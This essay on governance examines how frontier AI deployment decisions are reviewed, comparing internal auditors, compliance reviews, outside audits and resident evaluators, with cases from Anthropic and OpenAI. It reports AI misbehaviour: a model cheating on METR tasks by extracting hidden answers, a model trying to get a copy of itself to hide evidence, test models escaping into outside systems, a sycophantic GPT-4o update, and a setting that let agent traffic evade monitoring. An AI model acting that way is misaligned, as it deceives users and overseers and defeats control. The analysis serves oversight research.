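The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

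Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible safety reason, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help competitors do the same. A company would also want to remove such information for purely commercial reasons, and readers can't tell how much each motive contributed.

The redactions are a bigger problem here than in the pilot, where METR judged them small and reasonable. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Other experts might interpret that evidence differently, but they can't examine it. Because METR was allowed to say that important evidence was missing, readers can at least see how much they are relying on its judgement.

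The public version still gave some readers enough information to draw a stronger conclusion than Anthropic had. Cotra works for METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted text. She concluded from the published version and Anthropic's policy that the company had apparently already crossed the threshold. That same week, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later it announced that it had met it, but based this on expectations of future models, so it is unclear whether METR's findings had any influence.

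METR's access also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review of the August report.

### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic disclosed another miss in the August report. Developers use classifiers, which are automatic filters, to block exchanges that could help someone make a biological weapon. For about 11 months, some traffic to Anthropic's models ran without these filters, and the company did not notice. After discovering this, it retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though the rating remained no higher than "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

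The August report covers roughly six months, so several months of the gap must have come before February. Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February, therefore relied on a safeguard that had been missing from part of the traffic. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports dealt with sabotage and automated research, so METR had no particular reason to examine the biological filters.

Even a careful reader of the February report would probably have missed that some requests never reached the filter. An expert can examine how well a filter recognises dangerous requests and agree with the developer's figures without discovering such a gap. To find it, someone has to compare the traffic with the filter's records.

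Such a check can take little work. If one request in 100 bypasses the filter by mistake, a random sample of 300 requests has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one that did. For a gap affecting one request in 10,000, the same chance requires a sample of about 30,000, which a computer could still check automatically. A monthly check of this kind would probably have revealed a gap of either size within the first month or two, provided it sampled from all the traffic. A sample from the filter's own logs would never reveal the gap, because the logs would not include the requests that bypassed the filter.

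Catching this fault required routine work more than independence. An employee could have run the comparison, while an outside reviewer who only read documents could not have. But people outside the company probably know about the gap only because Anthropic reported it.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In the METR cases, the outside reviewers published their findings too late to affect a release. In April 2025, OpenAI released a model even though some of its testers had voiced unease beforehand.

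The release, on 25 April, was an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and on 2 May published an account of its mistakes, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

According to that account, the update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

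The numbers were less reassuring than they looked, because people tend to like a model that flatters them, so the trial users' approval was partly caused by the fault. The testers had a better chance of noticing it because they paid attention to how the model behaved as well as whether they liked it.

The testers' objection was vague, but delaying an update to a working chatbot does little harm, so even a fairly small chance of a serious fault could justify another week of testing. If the testers had been able to impose that week themselves, OpenAI might have built the missing test before the release instead of afterwards.

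OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the other results look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and a trial phase for volunteers. These changes address the error directly, but executives still decide whether an objection is serious enough to block a launch.

More than a year later, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned. He had left by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

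Robinson was well placed to see how the company's findings reached the public, and he gave up his job to make his point. He may also have had disagreements with colleagues that outsiders don't know about. His criticism deserves attention, but a complaint about culture is much harder to check than a miscounted survey answer or a missing filter. To test it, an outside reviewer would need drafts of the safety reports, staff objections to them and a record of how managers responded.

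## Which arrangement of review suits AI deployment decisions?

Companies usually plan the release of an AI model over weeks or months, much as a headquarters plans a deliberate strike. Reviewers have time to read the evidence, repeat a test and argue about the result. Many reviewers depend on the company for their careers or access, so they face much the same pressures as military lawyers.

The comparison is also weaker because nobody can undo a strike, while a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. The company can't do this once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

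By the formula given earlier, the harder a release is to undo, the less doubt is needed to justify a delay. Suppose a two-week delay does one unit of harm, and a faulty hosted model does four units before the company withdraws it. A reviewer should hold the release if the chance of a fault is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 per cent. If the same fault in a published model would do 99 units of harm, a chance above 1 per cent is enough.

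One release can also reach millions of people within days. A developer makes only a few such decisions a year, so it can have each one examined thoroughly, which no army could do for thousands of strikes. But that is too few decisions to show how often a reviewer misses a fault.

A model can do harm long before its release, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, whereas a strike does harm when the missile lands. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes similar failures at two other companies. Models under test at Anthropic reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and got into the systems of three organisations. A Meta model did the same to one company.

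Standards are also much less developed than in the law of war, where two competent military lawyers may disagree about what is "excessive" but at least start from the same text. For example, METR tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider either number robust.

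Reviewers of AI deployment decisions have one advantage over reviewers of airstrikes, because they can rerun a test on a saved copy of the model. The model may behave differently if it recognises the test, but rerunning the test still catches many human mistakes.

### Safety staff and internal auditors

The cheapest arrangement is to put safety specialists in the teams that build and launch the product. They hear about a design while colleagues can still change it, and they know which logs to read. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat supports relying on insiders. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal the evidence. METR found this reassuring, because a company that notices such things would probably notice worse behavior. It added that it might worry more if a later model seemed to misbehave less, since that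 model could have learned to evade the monitors.

Safety staff in a product team work to the same launch date as the rest of the team, usually under the same managers, and may also overlook the same problems. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic reviews its training environments for anything that might reward a model for seeking power, but it has not measured how well those reviews work, and some bad environments got through.

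Internal auditors, the third line of the Three Lines Model, report to the board rather than to management. Schuett argues for them in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Directors otherwise learn about risk mostly from the executives they are supposed to oversee. Auditors could tell them which safeguards don't work, and employees could raise concerns with someone outside their own management. Schuett concedes that senior management can capture internal auditors, that audits add friction, and that their value depends on whether the auditors can recognise bad practice.

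The friction depends heavily on what the auditors examine. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare audits of the model, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) and of governance. They rate model audits as the most expensive and the most likely to delay a release. They also expect the findings of these audits to go out of date fastest, because users keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems mostly don't interfere with a launch, and people with ordinary IT and security skills can do much of the work.

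Internal auditors should therefore probably focus on systems and governance, and leave most model testing to specialists. Auditors could find faults like the gap in Anthropic's biological filters without delaying any launch.

The auditors do not all have to be employees. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists and decides how much sensitive information each of them sees. This helps protect the company's secrets, but the executive would still work for the company, and real independence may be difficult in a fast-moving firm run by its founder.

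### Compliance reviews and outside audits

An outside reviewer could check only whether a company has followed its own safety policy. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the research group GovAI, argues for this approach. A company that expects such a review has more reason to follow its policy, and outsiders don't have to take its word that it did. The reviewer also doesn't have to decide how dangerous a model is, which helps when experts disagree about how to measure danger.

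The paper divides the design into six questions: who reviews, what information they use, how they judge compliance, what they publish, how the findings affect development and deployment, and when the reviews take place. For each question, it suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. A company worried about leaks could therefore start with the minimalist approach to publication but still let the reviewer see nearly everything.

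The weakness is that the company writes the policy. It can comply with lax rules, or change strict ones before the reviewer arrives. Anthropic, for example, revised its policy repeatedly in 2026. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the auditor checks compliance with the act's own requirements, such as publishing a safety framework.

Brundage and colleagues propose a much broader audit that would examine the whole company, because a sound verdict on one model can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might approve the public product while staff use a riskier version with wider permissions, or the company might change a filter setting the following week. A company can also secure its stored weights poorly even if it protects its public service well. They define four assurance levels to show how much an audit proves.

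| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What it can detect | What it would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, tested from outside, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
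| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, decision records and staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective use of favourable test results | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Every model in full, with authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
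| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this plus the hardware, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. METR's autumn investigation at Anthropic used interviews and internal data, which gave it much of the access that level 2 calls for, but it covered one subject and not the whole company.

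The levels are partly a remedy for false assurance. A reader who sees "audited by an independent expert" may assume far more than the expert established. In its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR told readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight because OpenAI could have blocked some of its conclusions, although METR had not changed any at OpenAI's request. A published level would give the same kind of warning in a standard form. It would help most at levels 1 and 2, where the auditor has to assume that the company is broadly honest.

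Who should pay evaluators is harder to settle. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that, until the field has a better mechanism, evaluators should generally charge a fair market rate to the organisations they work for. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also rules out such fees. Charging has an advantage, since a field that relies on donations may stay too small. But banning outcome-based fees doesn't solve the main problem, which is that a client can still hire someone more lenient next time, as the Gujarat factories could. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from a source other than the client only at level 3 and above. A common fund, with someone other than the developer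 choosing the auditor, would make sense at level 2 as well.

Money can't quickly produce more experts. Few organisations can do this work, and one of them, METR, has reviewed models or systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If one organisation reviews every company, a mistake in its methods will affect every review. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors bring in subcontractors. Gomez and colleagues assign some of the work to ordinary security auditors, which would free the scarce specialists to review the models.

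### Resident reviewers at AI companies

AI researchers usually call resident reviewers "embedded evaluators". Charnock and colleagues make the fullest case for them. They want outsiders to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, to work continuously, and to publish a detailed report at least every quarter. They would start with how the company monitors its AI agents, what those agents are able and allowed to do, and whether the models pursue goals nobody intended. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also cites the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants as a precedent.

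The best evidence comes from a METR researcher who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026. The researcher found that changing one software setting disguised the source of an AI agent's traffic, making Anthropic's systems much less likely to monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. An outsider who only questioned the finished model would not have found it.

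The research groups METR and Redwood Research learned less than they might have when they arrived at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. They had six days, couldn't query the model involved or directly access the infrastructure data, and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Reviewers who had already been there for months would have known which records existed and would have had the contracts in place.

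Current arrangements differ widely in what they allow assessors to do. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR has six people at Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still remove evidence from what they publish, as it did in November. At OpenAI, Apollo's team has to involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of review exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

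Security is the most serious reason for such limits. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, list seven risks of letting outsiders in. They include theft of the model, stolen passwords, accidental exposure and access that nobody cancels when the work ends. The framework maps these risks to six kinds of access, from sending the model questions to reaching the computers it runs on, so a company can match its precautions to the access it grants. The usual precautions are to give reviewers only what they need, for a limited time. Google supported the project, and the framework covers only models with secret weights, but it gives developers an alternative to refusing access altogether.

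Working on site reduces some of these risks, because reviewers can use the company's devices and don't need passwords that work over the internet. It raises others, because visitors overhear things. Charnock and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to wait before joining a competitor. They point out that a reviewer bound by such a rule could be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

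Companies also worry that a resident reviewer's notes could be used against them in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a judge ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. While reviews remain voluntary, only developers that invite reviewers take on this risk. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but readers would then see mainly the reviews that had gone well. A legal duty to accept reviewers would be fairer, because developers could no longer avoid the risk by refusing them.

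Reviewers with good access may still achieve little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these reviews "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions. None of the agreements described here gives a resident reviewer the power to hold a release.

### Developers' arguments for deciding themselves

Developers welcome outside evidence more readily than outside control. OpenAI describes independent evaluations as a supplement to the tests it runs under its own framework. According to Hurel and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees outside assessments as complementing internal ones. The developer's staff have usually spent months with a model that an outside evaluator may have seen for a few weeks.

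Confidentiality is the other main argument. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions.

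Developers' mistakes also hurt the developers themselves. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident had slowed its model development and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". And if an outsider could veto a release, executives might treat the outsider's approval as permission, as some commanders treat a lawyer's approval.

These are good reasons for developers to run the first tests and keep some details secret, but weaker reasons for letting only executives delay a launch. A reviewer can justify a two-week pause over one unexplained result without knowing more than the company does. The company also bears only part of the harm that a dangerous model could do, but nearly all the losses from launching late. When a competitor announces a launch, the company stands to lose more by waiting, but its model is no less dangerous.

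### Three weeks before a launch

Suppose a company finishes a model on day 0 and plans to offer it on its own servers from day 21. An audit at assurance level 2 takes months, so most of the reviewers have to start work before the final model exists. The arrangement below is hypothetical and goes further than any company's current practice.

| Reviewer | Start | Access | Question | Power to hold or publish |
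|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff in the product team | Months before | Everything the team has | Does the model pass the company's tests? | Can pause the launch for two days to repeat a test |
| Resident reviewers | Months before | That of employees who assess risk, including raw test records | Are the tests and the conclusions sound? | A written objection delays the launch until the board committee meets; can publish |
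| Internal auditors | Day 7 for this launch | Drafts, decisions and sign-offs | Is the board getting an accurate account? | Report to the board committee |
| Compliance reviewer | Day 10 | Test scores, sign-offs and the policy as it stood on day 0 | Does the launch follow the company's own rules? | Publishes a short finding at launch |
| Board's safety committee | Meets on day 17 | Every reviewer's report, unedited | Should the launch wait? | Can hold it for up to 14 days at a time |
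| Outside auditors | Months before, continuing afterwards | The whole company, at level 2 | Do the company's practices, including its other reviews, work? | Publish after the launch |

All developers pay into a fund that finances the resident reviewers and the outside auditors, and a separate body chooses both.

Under the company's policy, a model that completes more than 40 of 100 hacking exercises needs extra safeguards, which take four weeks to build. In the first version of the story, an honest mistake causes the test software to stop the model after one hour on each exercise instead of three. The model completes 30 exercises, fails 30 and runs out of time on 40. The software records the timeouts as failures, so the official score is 30.

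The safety staff set up the test themselves and see nothing odd in the result. The compliance reviewer would not catch the mistake either, because the test took place, the score was under the limit and the right people signed. On day 3 a resident reviewer asks for the full records of ten exercises chosen at random. Since 40 of the 100 exercises were cut short, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that her ten include at least one of them.

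She shows the safety staff, who use their two-day pause to repeat the test properly. The model now completes 42 exercises. The executives want to follow their own policy, so they move the launch to day 33, when the safeguards will be ready, and nobody has to overrule anyone. If she had asked for the records on day 17 instead, the launch would have been delayed by another two weeks. The outside auditors later check whether the same setting spoiled the tests of earlier models.

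She might have been wrong. If the model had been hopelessly stuck in every exercise that timed out, repeating the test would have wasted two days and some computing. A company can accept many false alarms when checking each one takes so little time and computing.

In the second version, the test works and the score is 42 from the start. The safeguards will be ready on day 30. On day 8 a competitor announces that it will release a similar model on day 16, and the chief executive wants to launch on day 15 and add the safeguards later. He proposes raising the limit from 40 to 45, arguing that 40 was always somewhat arbitrary. He may be right, since the standards are not well developed. The head of product safety first writes that the risk is "serious", then changes the word to "manageable" after talking with her manager.

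The resident reviewers have seen the score and object in writing on day 11, which rules out a launch on day 15. The internal auditors find both versions of the memo and send them to the board committee. This case is easy for the compliance reviewer, because the score of 42 is above the original limit of 40 and the company proposed the new limit only after it knew the score. On day 17 the committee holds the launch for 14 days, and the safeguards are in place by the end of the hold.

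The resident reviewers' skill mattered most in the first version. In the second, everyone involved knew the facts, so the outcome depended on whether someone outside the chief executive's control could delay the launch. The head of product safety was as capable as the reviewers but had more to lose.

The committee might also have given in, since directors want the company to succeed and a determined chief executive may be able to replace them. The resident reviewers' only remaining option would then be to publish, if their contract allowed it. Under its present agreement with OpenAI, Transluce could take a warning like this one to the board before a launch, but not to the public.

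Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a technical flaw, because early publication could help attackers. But if the same rule covered the residents' objection, the company could launch before the public heard about it. A contract could require reviewers to withhold details of a flaw until it is repaired, but let them announce immediately that they have an unresolved objection.

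If the executives had hidden the score or tested a weaker version of the model, the outside auditors might have missed it, because level 2 assumes that nobody is actively deceiving the auditors. The resident reviewers would have had a better chance of catching it if they could choose which copy of the model to test.

If the company planned to publish the weights, it should wait until the committee has explicitly approved the release and the company has answered the resident reviewers' objections in writing.
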